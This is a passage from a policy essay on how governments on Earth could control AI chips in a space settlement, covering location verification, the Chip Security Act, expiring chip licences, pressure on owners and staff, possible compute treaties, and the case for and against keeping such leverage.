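where c is the speed of light. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of that speed, and equipment along the route adds delays of its own. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, an unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error of that size.

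The method works much less well for the Moon. A reply from there takes about two and a half seconds, and a chip on Earth could imitate that delay by waiting before it answered. Delay can only prove that a chip is close to the questioner, so to confirm that a chip was on the Moon, a government would need a trusted station nearby, perhaps on a satellite in lunar orbit. Even then, location would usually be the wrong thing to check, because governments would know roughly where the settlement's chips were and would want to know what it was doing with them.

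Congress may soon require such checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among methods that include inspections, company statements and location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements.

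On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to add the bill to the annual defence package, along with two others on chip exports (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them. None of the three is law yet. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so companies such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing a complete ban.

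As drafted, the Chip Security Act might not apply to a space settlement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which covers chips exported or transferred "to or within a foreign country". The Moon is not a foreign country, and launching chips into space does not count as exporting them. Congress could close this gap by adding a few words about launches.

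### Licences that expire

Researchers have proposed a stronger control, in which a chip would stop working or slow down unless its owner kept renewing a licence. Each chip would carry a counter and a cryptographic key for verifying messages from the licensing authority. Each valid message would add a set number of hours or operations to the counter. When the counter reached zero, the chip would need another message to return to full speed.

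Earth could transmit renewed licences for 100,000 chips in about half a minute, assuming a kilobyte per licence and a link as fast as the one NASA tested on its Psyche spacecraft. Each licence would need to last through interruptions, such as the roughly two weeks every 26 months when the Sun disrupts radio links with Mars.

Such licences would let Earth restrict chips that a settlement already had. If Earth only cut off the supply of new chips, most of a fleet might still be working ten years later. With six-month licences, the whole fleet could stop within six months of Earth refusing to renew them, however many spares were in storage.

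The risks would be just as large. If the same chips ran the settlement's air supply, a missed renewal could kill people. Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could keep the chips running indefinitely or sell renewals to others. A determined settlement might also tamper with the hardware, and it would have years to try without inspectors nearby. Chipmakers would have to build in the mechanism before sale, so it would not affect chips already in use.

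| Control | Status in December 2026 | Effect on imported chips | Effect on chips of local design |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authority over owners** | Law | Yes | Yes, while the owners answer to a government on Earth |
| **Launch licence** | Law | Yes, before departure | Only through imported tools and supplies |
| **Export licence** | Law, but launches are exempt | Partial | Untested |
| **Location checks** | Nvidia's software in use; legal requirement before Congress | Yes, with a trusted station nearby | None |
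| **Expiring licences** | Proposed | Yes, if built in before sale | None |

Location checks and expiring licences depend on the chip designer's cooperation. A settlement that designed its own chips could leave them out. If it made a chip from an American design, it could remove the licensing circuit or replace the key with its own. Toolmakers might put similar locks on lithography machines, which would extend Earth's control to locally designed chips until the settlement could build its own tools.

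### Owners, staff, money and software

Earth would probably keep the most control over a privately owned settlement through its owner. SpaceX's lunar factories would belong to a company with staff, rockets and customers in the United States, and a government could threaten all of these without reaching the Moon. Informal pressure can also work. In September 2026, SpaceX, Blue Origin, Stoke Space and Starcloud withdrew from a French space summit after pressure from the White House, according to French officials and press reports cited by the Lowy Institute.

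A company's owners can also limit a government's control over it. The Atlantic Council points out that space companies with money from sovereign wealth funds serve "multiple masters", so an investor's government might resist an order from the company's home government. If a government owned the settlement itself, other countries would have to deal with that government directly, because there would be no separate owner to pressure.

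Earth would also keep some influence over staff who have families, savings or citizenship there. The United States already requires its citizens to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China, and it could make a similar rule for a settlement's fab. Such a rule would matter most if the settlement relied on engineers on Earth to diagnose faults or supervise robots. This influence would weaken as AI took over that work and as more residents spent their whole lives in the settlement.

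A settlement that got its income from selling computing to Earth would also need bank accounts and paying customers there. Sanctions could take both away. A settlement that produced most of what it used could manage without them.

Software would give Earth limited control. A company can cut off a customer's access to a model running on its own computers within seconds, but it cannot recall a model the settlement has already downloaded. The US government can restrict particular models by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a certain item needs an export licence (discussed in Morgan Lewis' *Red Flags Rising Episode on Chip Exports to Global Data Centers*, 2026). Such a letter could keep a new American model from a settlement, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing its own.

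### Could a treaty limit compute in space?

No treaty in force limits AI compute. Project DISCO, a technology policy site, notes that current AI rules assume a data centre stays in one place, within a government's jurisdiction. A future treaty that applied only to its members' territory would not cover the Moon, Mars or any orbit, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming them as territory.

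The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a better model for a compute treaty. It bans nuclear tests anywhere under a member's "jurisdiction or control" and explicitly includes outer space. The same wording in a compute treaty would cover registered satellites and, less certainly, factories that a member's companies built in space from local material. The United States could enforce part of such a treaty through launch licences, because the launch statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already requires officials to act consistently with US treaty obligations.

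JURIST's proposals for space would put some orbits under shared international management and require satellites to carry software that continually proves they are following privacy law. They would not cap computing power. A limit on training would need different evidence, such as how many chips a site had and how much power they drew. Visits under Article XII could help provide that evidence on the Moon, but members would have to agree on a new form of inspection for satellites.

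Amending the Outer Space Treaty to limit computing in space would be slow. Under Article XV, an amendment takes effect only once a majority of members accept it, and it binds only those that do, so a country that wanted to host unlimited computing could refuse.

### Should Earth keep its leverage?

The main argument for keeping leverage is that a dangerous AI model would not stay in the settlement that trained it. Even from Mars, the settlement could send it to Earth by laser within days. Most of the people at risk would be on Earth and have no vote in the settlement's decisions. If governments on Earth agreed to limit training, one site outside the agreement could defeat its purpose. Withholding chips would be a much milder way to prevent that than military force.

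Ellery, who wants settlers to end their dependence on Earth early, warns that choices made now about supply will constrain settlers later and could lead to "political strife". A government that controlled the chips in life-support systems could use that control in a dispute about taxes or mining as easily as in one about AI. Sastry and colleagues warned that compute controls on Earth could be abused in similar ways.

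Threats could also end Earth's leverage sooner, as the growth of China's tool industry under export controls suggests. Suppose a cut-off would cost a settlement $200 billion, and a $4.6 billion reserve of GPUs would prevent $150 billion of that loss. The reserve is worth buying if the settlement thinks the chance of a cut-off is above about 3 per cent. A $40 billion fab that prevented the remaining $50 billion loss would be worth building only if the chance were above 80 per cent.

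If chip licences expired without renewal, the reserve would be worthless in a cut-off. The fab would then prevent the full $200 billion loss, and the settlement would have reason to build it if the chance of a cut-off were above 20 per cent. These losses are invented, and a fab that relied on imported tools would prevent less of them. But even with other figures, a settlement would gain more from making its own chips if Earth had more control over imported ones.

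Governments could reduce that incentive by letting a settlement buy the tools to make simple chips for pumps, robots and life support, and restricting only large purchases of AI processors. The settlers could then survive a cut-off, which would address much of Ellery's concern. Ellery's plan for lunar electronics uses vacuum tubes, which could not train a frontier model.

Such a compromise would be hard to maintain, because a settlement that learned to make simple chips would also gain engineers and suppliers who could help it make better ones. Some settlers might also believe they needed frontier AI to govern themselves, especially if Earth's economy and armed forces depended on it.
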